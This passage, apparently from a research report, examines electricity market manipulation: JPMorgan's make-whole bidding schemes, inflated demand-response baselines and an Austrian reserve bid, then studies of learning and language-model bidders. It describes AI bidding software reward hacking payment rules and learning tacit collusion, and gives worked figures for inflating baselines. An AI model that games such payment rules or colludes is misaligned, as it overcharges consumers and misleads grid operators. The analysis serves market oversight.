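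CAISO asked FERC in March 2011 for a rule change to block the strategy, and FERC agreed. The traders then turned to other weaknesses. From April, they bid −$30 for the last hours of one day and $999 for midnight to 2 a.m. the next. CAISO's software planned one day at a time, so it had already committed the plants to run late in the evening before it received the $999 bids. Because large plants cannot stop instantly, the software had to keep buying power while they shut down, and CAISO paid $999 per MWh when the market price was about $12.

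JPMorgan had tried a similar idea at a plant in Michigan, in the market run by the Midwest operator, MISO. On Saturday, 30 October 2010, the traders learned that the plant had sold power for the last four hours of Sunday. They then changed its bids for Monday, raising the minimum running time from 4 hours to 20 and the price for the first 14 hours from $80 to $1,000. MISO's software kept plants on for their minimum running time, so it would have run this one for another 16 hours. JPMorgan would have collected about $2.5 million in make-whole payments for power that took $123,000 of gas to generate, but a MISO operator intervened. JPMorgan's compliance staff wrote that the 20-hour minimum did not match the plant's equipment.

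Some attempts failed. In February 2011, JPMorgan's traders bid low and high in alternate hours in MISO, hoping to collect high payments while the units changed output. MISO's software blocked make-whole payments during those periods, and JPMorgan lost $139,000 in a day.

FERC's investigators identified 12 strategies, ten of which began during the investigation. CAISO and MISO responded with five requests for rule changes, four of them emergency requests that took effect from the day of filing. CAISO also recalculated past payments after correcting its formula. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) puts the expected repayments at $52 million.

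In July 2013, JPMorgan settled with FERC, agreeing to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million in profits, $124 million of it to customers in California. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. FERC's investigators had concluded that JPMorgan's bids were designed to lose money at market prices because the losses triggered larger payments elsewhere. In California's earlier crisis, by contrast, sellers profited from the market price itself.

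### Inflated baselines

Operators also pay customers to use less electricity when supply is short. No meter can record consumption that did not happen, so the operator estimates what the customer would otherwise have used. This estimate is the baseline, and it usually comes from the customer's recent consumption. The payment is then

payment = rate × (baseline − actual use)

A customer in a demand response program can raise its payment by using less electricity during the event, as the operator intends, or by using more while the operator is measuring the baseline.

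FERC's staff accused Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, of raising its baseline. The mill normally generated much of its own electricity. According to the staff, it cut back its generators while New England's system operator was setting the baseline, so it bought more electricity from the grid. FERC later listed the 2012 case among those that at least partly concerned manipulation that broke no specific market rule.

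Suppose a mill uses 100 MW, generates 90 MW and buys the other 10 MW. If it cuts its own generation to 50 MW for a week, it buys 50 MW, and the operator sets its baseline at 50 MW. The mill then returns to normal, buys 10 MW and collects payment for a 40 MW reduction, although the grid has gained nothing compared with normal operation. The mill has paid for one week of extra grid power, but it could keep collecting for as long as the operator uses the false baseline.

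Lucy Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks* (2026), an independent review for the British government, raises the possibility of similar behaviour in homes. 凤凰网's *英国拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage of the review, gives the example of Britain's Demand Flexibility Service, which pays households to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. If the operator usually asks for reductions at 7 p.m., an algorithm could run a heat pump or charge a home battery at that hour on other days to raise the baseline.

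Suppose a household would normally use 1.0 kWh in the relevant hour. Its software raises the baseline to 1.5 kWh and then cuts consumption to 0.8 kWh during the event.

| | Honest baseline | Inflated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 kWh | 1.5 kWh |
| Use during the event | 0.8 kWh | 0.8 kWh |
| Reduction the operator pays for | 0.2 kWh | 0.7 kWh |
| Actual reduction | 0.2 kWh | 0.2 kWh |

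The operator pays for 3.5 times the reduction it receives. It may also misjudge how much reduction it can count on. With a million such homes, its records would show a reduction of 700 MWh when consumption had fallen by only 200 MWh. The extra consumption on other days would also occur in the early evening, when supply may already be tight.

Inflating a baseline can be cheap. Suppose the operator averages consumption over ten earlier evenings and pays £3 per kWh for reductions. A heat pump that uses an extra 0.5 kWh on each of those evenings, at 25p per kWh, adds £1.25 to the household's bill. A battery can do this for less because the household can use the stored energy later. If power at 7 p.m. costs 10p more per kWh than when the battery would otherwise have charged, the total cost is 50p plus the cost of energy lost in storage. In both cases, the higher baseline adds £1.50 to the payment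 for every event.

Few people would rearrange their evenings for such a small amount, but software that controls 100,000 homes could do it with almost no extra effort. Yu argues, according to 凤凰网, that people already game electricity markets and that AI could do so quickly, continuously and on a large scale.

### A €15,000 bid in Austria

An operator that needs reserves immediately may have to accept whatever price the last available bidder asks. *Millionenbetrug an österreichischer Strombörse* (Groll, 2026) reports that this happened to Austria's transmission operator, Austrian Power Grid (APG), around late 2024. There was too much electricity on the grid, so APG had to pay power plants to cut output or batteries to charge. It ran short of offers and had to turn to the last bidder, which was asking €15,000 per MWh.

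Because the market paid a uniform price, every other accepted seller also received €15,000 per MWh, whatever it had bid. APG paid about €5 million extra. At €15,000 per MWh, that buys only about 330 MWh, roughly what a medium-sized gas plant produces in an hour.

In the earlier example, generator C could charge whatever it wanted once the transmission line was full because the city could not do without it. The Austrian bidder appeared just as necessary, but the energy regulator, E-Control, concluded that it could not fully carry out its submitted plan for providing the service and that the flexible capacity in the plan did not exist. Other countries had to supply the physical balancing. E-Control found that the bidder had placed the offer with abusive intent and had also broken registration rules.

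The missing capacity was important evidence because an extreme price does not prove abuse by itself. Austrian Power Grid's *Regelreservemärkte und Entwicklungen* shows that prices also reached €15,000 per MWh for extra power in the European reserve market that Austria joined in June 2023. APG observed that sellers under uniform pricing should in theory bid their marginal costs, but that it could not always see how the bids related to costs. A seller can defend a very high price by citing unusual costs or risks, but selling something that does not exist is much harder to defend. Bundesnetzagentur's *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market* (2021) describes how Germany's regulator also punished such sales with fines over the imbalances of June 2019.

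APG added the €5 million to its network costs, so electricity customers paid it. E-Control fined the Austrian bidder €200,000, taking into account its clean record and cooperation. The fine was not yet final in November 2026. According to the legal database Jusline, Austrian law now allows fines of up to €5 million for market manipulation. APG and E-Control would not name the company, which remains on the list of approved participants.

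The fine equals 4% of the €5 million in extra cost. This comparison may make the fine look more lenient than it was, because many sellers shared that money and the bidder's own gain is not public. But the other sellers could benefit without taking part in the scheme, and fining one bidder does not return their windfall to customers.

### Why profit-seeking software might find the same gaps

In all these cases, a payment depended on something that a bidder could change cheaply. Market designers use bids, past consumption and declared capacity because they cannot directly observe true costs, real savings or what a plant will do in an emergency. If m is the measured quantity, R(m) the payment it produces and K(m) the bidder's cost of changing it, raising m is profitable as long as

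R′(m) > K′(m)

This condition does not include the value to the grid. In the household example, raising every evening's baseline by another kWh costs £2.50 with a heat pump and earns £3 at each event, even though it saves no power.

A learning bidder trained on profit responds to the same comparison. Its feedback is usually a sum of money, and a dollar from a make-whole payment counts as much as a dollar from selling useful power. On 22 September 2010, the Huntington Beach unit would probably have stayed off and earned nothing if JPMorgan had bid its true cost. The manipulative bids earned $125,382. A learning bidder that tried both would become more likely to repeat the manipulative bids, even if nobody had told it to exploit the payment rule. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the system's designers did not intend.

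CAISO and MISO sent JPMorgan's traders daily reports on which plants would run, at what output and at what price. FERC found that the traders tested their strategies, watched how the market software responded and could then usually predict the results. Automated bidding would make such testing easier, particularly in a market that clears every five minutes.

Software can find such a strategy without learning from experience. If an engineer gives an optimiser the full payment rules and tells it to maximise total revenue, it may calculate the manipulative bids directly. The engineer might include make-whole payments innocently, because leaving them out would misstate the plant's income.

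Bidding software could still have difficulty finding the strategy. JPMorgan's first scheme required a high price for minimum output, a negative price for the rest and a suitable real-time bid the next day. A bidder that tried only the negative price could lose money and never discover that the combination was profitable. Some payments may arrive too late to affect learning, or the software's measure of profit may exclude them. An owner can also limit which bids the software may try. Training in a simulated market would remove the risk of losing money on failed experiments, but the software would find only the gaps in the market rules that the simulation reproduced.

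None of these cases shows that an algorithm discovered an exploit by itself. A trading team in Houston designed JPMorgan's bids, and Groll does not mention any algorithm in the Austrian case. 凤凰网 describes AI as already exploiting British payments, but its baseline example only explains how the scheme would work and does not identify anyone who has used it. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) treats it as an open question whether current market rules will remain robust when AI systems coordinate activity at greater speed and scale.

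The historical evidence shows more about weaknesses in market rules than about whether software would exploit them. People have repeatedly found payment rules that reward behaviour of no use to the grid, sometimes within weeks of an operator closing the previous gap. Whether a learning bidder would find such rules depends on what it can try and what feedback it receives. If it did, investigators might have less evidence of the intent that FERC's anti-manipulation rule requires. JPMorgan's staff left a spreadsheet projecting future profits from the strategy and a presentation reporting the make-whole payments it had already brought in, whereas a learning bidder might leave only a record of its bids and earnings.

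## What changes when a learning algorithm chooses the bids

Some bidding programs calculate their bids from a price forecast, others learn by trial and error, and a few experimental ones use a language model. A market rule that rewards truthful bidding by one kind of program may not reward it by another.

### Forecasts and optimisation

Most commercial battery software appears to forecast prices and then calculate the most profitable bids. Fluence (2026), a battery company whose Mosaic software supports 11 GW of wind, solar and battery capacity in the NEM, describes this method in a submission to the Australian government. Machine learning forecasts prices, and an optimiser then sets the bids within the limits of the market's rules, the battery's physical condition and the owner's settings. Traders can override the program and enter a bid by hand.

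Whether an optimiser bids truthfully for a battery depends on how it models prices. If it treats prices as fixed, its best bid is the battery's opportunity cost. If it models the effect of the battery's own bids on the price, it will add the profitable markup without trial and error.

Fluence calls reinforcement learning impractical for batteries because it cannot reliably respect limits such as warranty conditions. Fluence made this claim while opposing new misconduct rules for bidding systems, so it had an interest in playing down the risk. However, an engineer could let a learning algorithm propose bids and use a separate program to block any that the battery cannot deliver. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that market participants are increasingly experimenting with learning-based bidding. Because bidding software is proprietary, outsiders cannot readily tell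 how many plants it controls.

### Learning from profit

In reinforcement learning, a program observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. For a battery, the state might be the time, the price forecast and the state of charge. The action is a bid, and the reward is the profit. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future profit from taking action a in state s. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

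Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the profit just earned, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how fast new results replace old ones. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future profit counts. Suppose the estimate for a $90 bid is $100, the bid earns $60, and the best estimate in the next state is $80. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (60 + 0.9 × 80), or $103.20. The program usually chooses the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another at random.

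Nothing in the learning procedure favours bidding true costs. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power systems for testing reinforcement learning, includes a market in which generating companies on a small network learn to bid. Together they earned £6,900 a day when they bid their true costs and £395,000 a day with the bids they learned. A fixed, medium-sized markup earned £303,000, and bidding the maximum allowed price earned £598,000. The learned bids were more profitable than the medium markup even though they produced slightly lower prices at high demand, about £45 per MWh rather than £50.

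A learning algorithm can earn a high profit without finding its best bid. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which one algorithm faces a rival that always bids its own cost. The researcher can then calculate the optimal bid and measure how far the algorithm falls short.

### Asking a language model

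A language model can bid without first training in the market. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated ten households selling solar power to ten others. Each model received its role, the market's rules, the bids and rewards of the last ten rounds, and an instruction to maximise its surplus over future rounds. Households could also trade with the utility, which bought power at 10 cents per kWh and sold it at 20.

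The language models traded successfully from the start, whereas a simple trial-and-error algorithm needed about 40 rounds to catch up. The equilibrium price was 15 cents, but the price among the language models rose from about 14 cents to 18 over 100 rounds and was still climbing at the end. The trial-and-error bidders settled at about 16.5 cents. Lotfi and colleagues attribute the language models' rising price to sellers seeing from past rounds that buyers kept accepting higher prices, since a buyer who refused would have to pay the utility 20 cents.

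This was a simulation with one model, gpt-5-mini. Lotfi and colleagues write that power companies and researchers have mostly used language models for supporting tasks such as price forecasting. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) compares language models with people in several standard auctions and finds that the auction formats rank in the same order for both. That is some reason to expect auction rules to have similar effects on language models and people, but not in a market where the same agents meet every day.

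### Regret

Many theoretical results concern algorithms that minimise regret, the profit a bidder lost compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If uₜ(b) is the profit that bid b would have earned in round t, given what everyone else bid, and bₜ is the bid actually made, then regret after T rounds is

R(T) = max over b of Σ uₜ(b) − Σ uₜ(bₜ)

Suppose a plant with a cost of $20 per MWh offers 1 MWh per round in a pay-as-bid auction. The highest bids the operator would have accepted in three rounds were $30, $45 and $30. The plant bid $40 each time, won once and made a $20 profit. The best fixed bid, $30, would have won every round and made a $30 profit, so the plant's regret is $10. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round, R(T)/T, approaches zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

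Multiplicative weights is a common learning algorithm. It gives every possible bid a weight, raises the weights of bids that would have done well, and picks each bid with probability proportional to its weight. It belongs to a class called mean-based algorithms, which almost never choose a bid whose average result so far is clearly worse than another's.

Bidders can have low regret without bidding truthfully or even competitively. *Learning to Bid in Forward Electricity Markets Using a No-Regret Algorithm* (2024) notes that if every bidder uses such an algorithm, their bids over time approach a coarse-correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint bids in which no bidder would gain by switching to one fixed bid. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example with two buyers who each value an item at 1. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its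 own bid, the buyers could always match each other's bids and divide their time equally between bidding 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. Neither would have any regret, and the winner would pay 0.46 on average, far below the competitive price of about 1.

The calculation allows this because it holds rivals' bids fixed instead of accounting for how they would have responded to a different bid. Mean-based algorithms cannot settle into this particular pattern. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) extends such protection to a broader class of learners.

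### How simple learners end up with low bids

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) tested two Q-learning buyers who both valued an item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each simulation ran for a million auctions. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the losing bid, both learners ended up bidding 0.95. In first-price auctions, the average price was only 0.24. In a power auction, where the bidders are sellers, the equivalent of this low price would be offers far above cost.

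The cause is an incentive to win by as little as possible. Suppose both learners in a first-price auction bid 0.30. One tries 0.35, starts winning every round, and has no reason to go higher. The other keeps losing, tries other bids, and eventually reaches 0.35 as well. Each now wins half the time, as before, but pays more. Because the algorithm updates only its estimate for the bid it just made, its estimate for 0.30 still reflects the earlier, more profitable period. Both learners drift back to 0.30, and the cycle repeats. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid does not affect what it pays, so it has no incentive to lower a high bid.

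Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. One was that second-price auctions have a dominant strategy, which might be easier to learn. But auctions that charged a mixture of the two bids have no dominant strategy, and they still produced competitive bids when the mixture was close to second-price. Learners that started with low bids in second-price auctions also abandoned them.

The problem disappeared when first-price bidders were told the lowest bid that would have won, because the algorithm could then update its estimates for every bid after every round. Once the rival had moved to 0.35, for example, the algorithm could lower its estimate for 0.30, which would no longer win.

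Later simulations suggest that the choice of auction format is less decisive. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) varied many features of the auction and the algorithms at once. Among Q-learners with constant values, auction format made almost no difference to revenue, while changing the number of bidders shifted it by about 11%. Second-price auctions raised more revenue from contextual bandits, which learn how the best bid varies with current conditions. First-price auctions raised more from programs that pace their bids to make a budget last.

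*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) finds that Q-learners bid significantly higher in first-price auctions against a different algorithm than against a copy of themselves. A market of identical bidding programs may therefore be less competitive than one with the same number of varied programs.

### Owners who mislead their own software

An owner usually gives bidding software a cost or value and lets it work out the bids. Kolumbus and Nisan find that the owner can gain by entering a false figure, even in a second-price auction, the standard example of a truthful rule.

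In one simulation, two programs use multiplicative weights to bid for buyers with values of 1 and 0.5. The program with the higher value soon learns to bid above 0.5 and wins every round. From then on, the losing program earns zero whatever it bids, so it gets no feedback that would push its bids up to 0.5. Its bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5, so the winner pays about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5.

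A buyer whose true value is 0.4 can gain by overstating it. If it enters 0.4, it loses to the rival with a value of 0.5. If it enters 1, it wins every round, pays about 0.27 and makes a profit of about 0.13.

The same arithmetic works in reverse for sellers. Suppose an operator needs 1 MWh, has a price cap of $100, and buys from the lower-bidding of two plants at the price the other one bid. The plants' true costs are $50 and $60. If both owners enter their true costs into their bidding software, the $50 plant runs. If the owner of the $60 plant enters $0 instead, its software learns to bid below $50 every time. The other program's losing bids stay scattered between $50 and $100 and average about $73, so the $60 plant earns about $13 per MWh and the grid runs the more expensive plant. Understating its cost is risky for the owner, because the price may fall below $60 if the other owner does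 the same.

In a first-price auction, the winning program keeps testing lower bids, so the losing program occasionally wins when it bids close to its true value. These wins are enough to keep its bids there. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based programs settle into a stable pattern, the winner pays approximately the other bidder's value. An owner then gains nothing in the long run by giving its program a false value.

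Auction rules that are truthful for people are not always truthful when people bid through software. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) extends this result from second-price auctions to other truthful auctions that do not use chance. For programs that learn by multiplicative weights, the loser never learns to bid its true value if the winner learns at least as fast. If the loser learns strictly faster, it learns to bid truthfully in many of these auctions, including second-price ones.

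Banchio and Skrzypacz's second-price learners did not have this problem, partly because both buyers had the same value, so a losing program could always find a higher bid that was profitable. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mainly on whether the ranking of the bidders stays the same. If values change from round to round, each program sometimes wins and learns what its bids are worth.

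Where the ranking is stable, the auctioneer can add randomness so that the lower-value bidder occasionally wins. In a power market, this would mean sometimes running a more expensive plant on purpose. Aggarwal and colleagues show that the auctioneer can limit the loss by randomising only during an initial learning period and then switching to an ordinary second-price auction. But new plants and new software keep arriving in a power market, so the learning period would never end.

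### When the rules change over time

A learner can also lose money to whoever sets the rules. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer using a mean-based algorithm. In each round, the buyer's value is 0.25 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4, or 1 with probability 1/4. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 0.25 per round.

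The seller can do better by giving the item away for the first half of the rounds and charging 1 for it in the second half. When the buyer's value is 0.5, the algorithm gains 0.5 in each free round, so its average gain from buying is still positive after the price rises. It keeps buying at a loss until the last round, when the earlier gains run out. When the value is 0.25, it stops after two-thirds of all the rounds. The seller earns 0.33 per round, and a more elaborate version of the scheme can take almost the entire value of the items.

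Braverman and colleagues construct a no-regret algorithm that resists such schemes. For each possible value, it also checks whether it would have done better by following the bids it makes when its value is lower. In the example, this check would show that a program with a value of 0.5 should have stopped buying when the program with a value of 0.25 did.

A system operator normally publishes its rules and does not try to maximise revenue, so it has little reason to exploit bidding software in this way. The risk is greater for a household whose software sells flexibility to a private company. Suppose a service costs 25p a day to provide, and the company pays 50p a day for 100 days, then nothing. Mean-based software could keep providing the service at a loss for almost another 100 days.

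Bidders can take advantage of changing rules as well. Suppose an operator limits each plant's bids tomorrow according to what it bids today. A bid that loses money today may then be worthwhile because it loosens the limit. If it costs the plant L today and adds G to its profit on each of the next k days, it pays when

L < G (γ + γ² + … + γᵏ)

Suppose an inflated bid loses $1,000 today and gains $300 on each of the next seven days. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the later gains are worth about $2,018 today, so the bid is profitable. With a discount factor of 0.5, they are worth only about $298, and it isn't. A household that uses extra power to raise its baseline faces the same choice.

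The rule could make truthful bidding the best strategy on any single day and still reward this behaviour. A program can learn it only if its state includes the current limit and its discount factor is high enough for the later profit to count. How high depends on the length of a step, since a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute interval values a dollar earned tomorrow at about 6 cents today. Ordinary regret would not capture the opportunity, because it is calculated with the limit in each round held fixed.

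### From one item to a power market

Kolumbus and Nisan proved their main results for two bidders with fixed values competing for a single item, as did Aggarwal and colleagues. Braverman and colleagues' proofs concern one buyer and one item. Banchio and Skrzypacz's results and Rawat's come from simulations. Several conditions would have to hold before any of these results applied to a power market.

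In a uniform-price auction, the seller whose bid sets the price receives its own bid, as in a first-price auction. Sellers with lower bids receive a price set by another seller's bid, as in a second-price auction. A company with several plants can be in both positions at once, which gives it an incentive to raise one plant's bid so that the others earn more. Neither single-item format captures this incentive.

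The misreporting result also holds only if the ranking of winners and losers is stable. Wind, demand and equipment faults change which plants run, so a gas plant that loses at noon may win at 7 p.m. That variation should help its software learn. A plant that runs only a few hours a year provides its software with much less information.

Feedback also differs, because software in the NEM can use the bids that AEMO publishes to calculate what other bids would have earned. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, this kind of information made bidding competitive. But their algorithms had no memory of rivals' past bids, and a more capable program could use such memory to coordinate.

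Research on auctions for many identical units is closer to electricity markets. *Learning to Bid in FCR Markets* (2026) shows that a bidder in a market for frequency reserves can treat the market as a uniform-price auction and learn with low regret. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) notes that earlier work had proved weaker learning guarantees under uniform pricing than under pay-as-bid for bidders who see only the price and their own sales. That suggested uniform pricing was harder to learn, though a weak guarantee does not show that an algorithm will do badly.

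*Learning in Repeated Multi-Unit Pay-As-Bid Auctions* (2023) finds that no-regret bidders settle faster and pay the auctioneer more under pay-as-bid than under uniform pricing. For an operator buying power, the equivalent would be a lower bill. The finding agrees with Kolumbus and Nisan's single-item results, in which the first-price auction also did better, but conflicts with Banchio and Skrzypacz's. Different algorithms may explain the conflict, so an operator would need to know what software its bidders use before changing the payment rule on these grounds.

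### Why better bidders can lower costs

Bidding badly is also expensive. Hortaçsu and Puller calculated how much profit each firm gave up in the Texas balancing market, where small firms submitted steep bids. Reliant, one of the largest firms, achieved 79% of its potential gain from taking part, while many small firms achieved less than 20%. Guadalupe Power Partners gained about $140 an hour out of a possible $2,380, because it bid so high that the operator took an average of 12 MW from it instead of 396.

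Simple software could have recovered most of the missing profit. Hortaçsu and Puller tested a rule that assumed rivals would repeat their total bids from three days earlier and calculated the best response. Firms could work out those earlier totals from public data. Across all firms, the rule would have gained an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for bids chosen with perfect hindsight.

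*Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much the market would save if small firms bid better. In its model, the least sophisticated firms do not respond to rivals, and firms at each higher level respond to those at lower levels. Raising the six smallest firms to the level of the median firm would reduce production costs by 6.95% in hours when the market needed extra power. Most of that saving, a 6.22% reduction, would occur even if rivals did not change their bids, because the operator could use cheap plants whose owners had previously bid too high for them to be selected.

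These figures cover only the small balancing market, and they measure production costs, not what buyers paid. More sophisticated firms may also charge more. When a nuclear plant shut down for about two months in 2002 and competition weakened, the three largest firms responded with steeper bids, but the three smallest did not.

The savings also depend on who takes over the bidding. Hortaçsu and colleagues find that a merger between a large, sophisticated firm and a small, unsophisticated one would lower production costs even though it left fewer competitors. If the large firm merged with a medium-sized one, the added market power would outweigh the better bidding and costs would rise. They note that the same calculation could represent a firm that stays independent but hires a larger competitor to bid for it.

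## Whether learning bidders collude in simulated power markets

Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners had no memory of a rival's earlier bids, so they could not punish a rival for undercutting them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave Q-learners that memory in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simulated sellers of similar products repeatedly chose from 15 prices, knowing what both had charged in the previous period. Each learned by trial and error to maximise its own long-term profit. They could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

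Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is a seller's average profit, πᴺ its profit in the competitive equilibrium of a single round, and πᴹ its profit if both charge the monopoly price. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Δ averaged between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning speeds and amounts of experimentation. If one program cut its price, the other also charged less for a while, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This punishment made undercutting unprofitable.

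Collusion of this kind requires memory and patience, because a seller has to notice a price cut and care about what happens afterwards. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, Δ fell from over 0.8 to 0.16. Rounding could explain about 0.12 of the remaining 0.16, since the exact competitive price was not among the 15 available. Removing the programs' memory also brought profits close to the competitive level.

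The experiment modeled ordinary price competition, not an electricity market, and the programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would be about eight years of five-minute intervals in the NEM, although prices began to rise much earlier.

### Other explanations for high prices

High prices alone do not prove that bidders are colluding. In the earlier example, B can use its own market power to bid just under $80 without A's cooperation.

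High prices do not prove market power, because bidders may have failed to learn that a lower bid would earn them more. Calvano and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which Q-learners restricted output and so raised prices. The effect was even larger when the learners had no memory and ignored future profits, conditions that rule out collusion.

The explanation affects what a regulator should do. A new transmission line might remove B's market power without correcting a mistake in its software. A mistaken bidder should lose business once a competitor installs a better program, whereas successful colluders have no reason to change.

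### Batteries that stop experimenting too soon

*Artificial Intelligence* (Abada and Lambin, 2020) applied Q-learning to companies that buy and sell electricity with batteries. *Algorithms in Power Markets*, also by Abada and Lambin, describes the setting as a few companies that each run a fleet of batteries for a large number of households. Each company's program tries to maximise the gains of its own households and learns only from past prices and payoffs. It has no information about the market's structure or whether it has competitors.

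The programs quickly learned to earn profits above the competitive level, which left consumers worse off and reduced overall welfare. Battery owners can generally do this by trading less than they could, because charging less at midday and discharging less in the evening preserves the price difference they profit from.

Abada and Lambin call the results "seemingly collusive" because they could come from imperfect exploration, in which the programs did not try the alternatives often enough. Suppose two companies each choose daily between using their batteries fully and holding some capacity back. Their daily profits are as follows.

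| | Rival holds back | Rival trades fully |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | $10 | $1 |
| Company trades fully | $14 | $4 |

Trading fully earns more whatever the rival does. But suppose the company's program estimates that holding back earns $10 and trading fully earns $5, because it mostly tried trading fully when its rival was doing the same. If the rival now holds back, trading fully would earn $14. With a learning rate of 0.1, and leaving future profits aside, one trial raises the estimate for trading fully only from $5 to $5.90. The program needs eight trials before that estimate exceeds $10. If it stops experimenting sooner, it will keep holding back. The rival can get stuck in the same way, and both then earn $10 a day although neither has threatened the other.

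In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) analyse a similar game between Q-learners that have no memory and therefore cannot punish. These learners can get stuck cooperating if their experimentation fades too quickly, but they do not settle on cooperation if they keep experimenting at a constant rate for long enough. More experimentation also made cooperation less common in a simulated market where the learners could remember the previous period.

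Abada and Lambin tested several ways for a regulator to intervene. They first added a participant that tried to maximise social welfare or reduce the excess profits, but it had no significant effect. Giving each small battery an independent algorithm worked better, as did letting a regulated body, such as the transmission operator, trade while the algorithms were still learning. If the excess profits come from poor exploration, such a trader could help by exposing the algorithms to conditions they would otherwise rarely encounter. Abada and Lambin acknowledge that both measures may be hard to implement. Independent algorithms, for example, would prevent one company from using a single program to coordinate thousands of batteries.

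Zhang (2023), in *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets*, again tried adding a welfare-maximising participant, both in Abada and Lambin's model and in a simpler one, but this failed in both. Limits on battery size and output did not help either, but taxes or a system of rewards and punishments could raise welfare. These measures change the profit from holding back, so they do not rely on another trader to discipline the market.

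### Four generators on a congested network

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, by Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, tests directly for punishment in a simulated power market. Four generators serve a network with seven connection points (buses). Their total capacity is 157 MW and demand never exceeds 96 MW, so no generator is pivotal unless transmission limits block some of the others' power.

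A separate program bids for each generator. Its bid starts at the generator's true cost c and rises in a straight line with output q:

bid(q) = c + βq / Q

Q is the generator's capacity, and the program sets only the slope β, from 0 to 4,000. A slope of zero means bidding true cost at every level of output. After each round, the program receives data on its own output, its profit and the price at every bus, but not on its rivals' bids.

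Seredyński and Tsaousoglou created 18 market environments by combining three levels of demand, three degrees of difference between the generators' costs, and a network with or without transmission limits. They trained the programs for 100,000 market rounds in each. Prices were only modestly above the competitive level without transmission limits but much higher with them, especially when demand was high and the generators had similar costs.

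Seredyński and Tsaousoglou looked for collusion in environments where behaviour was fairly stable, bids had not reached the maximum, and a generator could gain in the short run by changing its bid. They ran three tests on each of the three environments that qualified, all of which had transmission limits.

After training the bidders, the researchers made one generator bid whatever would earn it the most in the next round if its rivals repeated their latest bids. If the rivals are colluding, they should punish this deviation by lowering their bids until it is no longer profitable, and then gradually raise them again.

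The researchers retrained the programs with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits. If collusion was holding bids up, this change should lower them.

Starting from the learned bids, the generators took turns switching to their most profitable bid given the others' current bids, a procedure called iterated best response. If the learned bids were collusive, the first generator to switch should profit at first but end up earning less than it did before switching, as the others respond and competition returns.

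| Environment | Rivals punished a deviator | Effect of removing memory and foresight | Iterated best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Yes, all three rivals | Punishment disappeared, but bids did not consistently fall | Early gains, then generally lower profits |
| Low demand, moderate cost differences | Yes, mainly two rivals | Punishment disappeared, but bids did not consistently fall | Early gains, then lower profits for everyone |
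| Medium demand, large cost differences | No | Little change in bids, and still no punishment | No such pattern |

In the environment with moderate cost differences, one generator barely reacted to the deviation. The other two could make the deviation unprofitable without its help, so it had a reason to leave the punishment to them. In the medium-demand environment, the deviator kept its gain.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that behaviour in the two low-demand environments is consistent with tacit collusion. They attribute the high prices in the medium-demand environment to market power created by the network's limits. Because they deliberately tested the most suspicious environments, the two-out-of-three result can't be used to estimate how common collusion would be.

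### How much of the markup comes from collusion

Removing memory and foresight gives the least support for collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count the disappearance of punishment as evidence of collusion, but a program with almost no memory can hardly respond to what a rival did earlier. The more informative prediction was that bids would fall if the programs had been colluding, and bids did not fall consistently. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the same kind of change removed most of the excess profit.

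The programs on the congested network therefore seem to have learned to punish deviations, but the punishments may not be why prices stayed high. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou acknowledge that market power from the network explains part of the markup even in the two low-demand environments. Their results do not show how much of the markup would remain if the generators stopped colluding.

The training method may also have made coordination easier. Each generator had one neural network, the actor, that chose its bids and another, the critic, that estimated future profits and guided the actor's learning. The critics could use joint information about the whole market during training, but afterward each actor bid using only its own history. Competing owners would not normally share the information available to the critics, although a provider that bids for several owners might have access to it.

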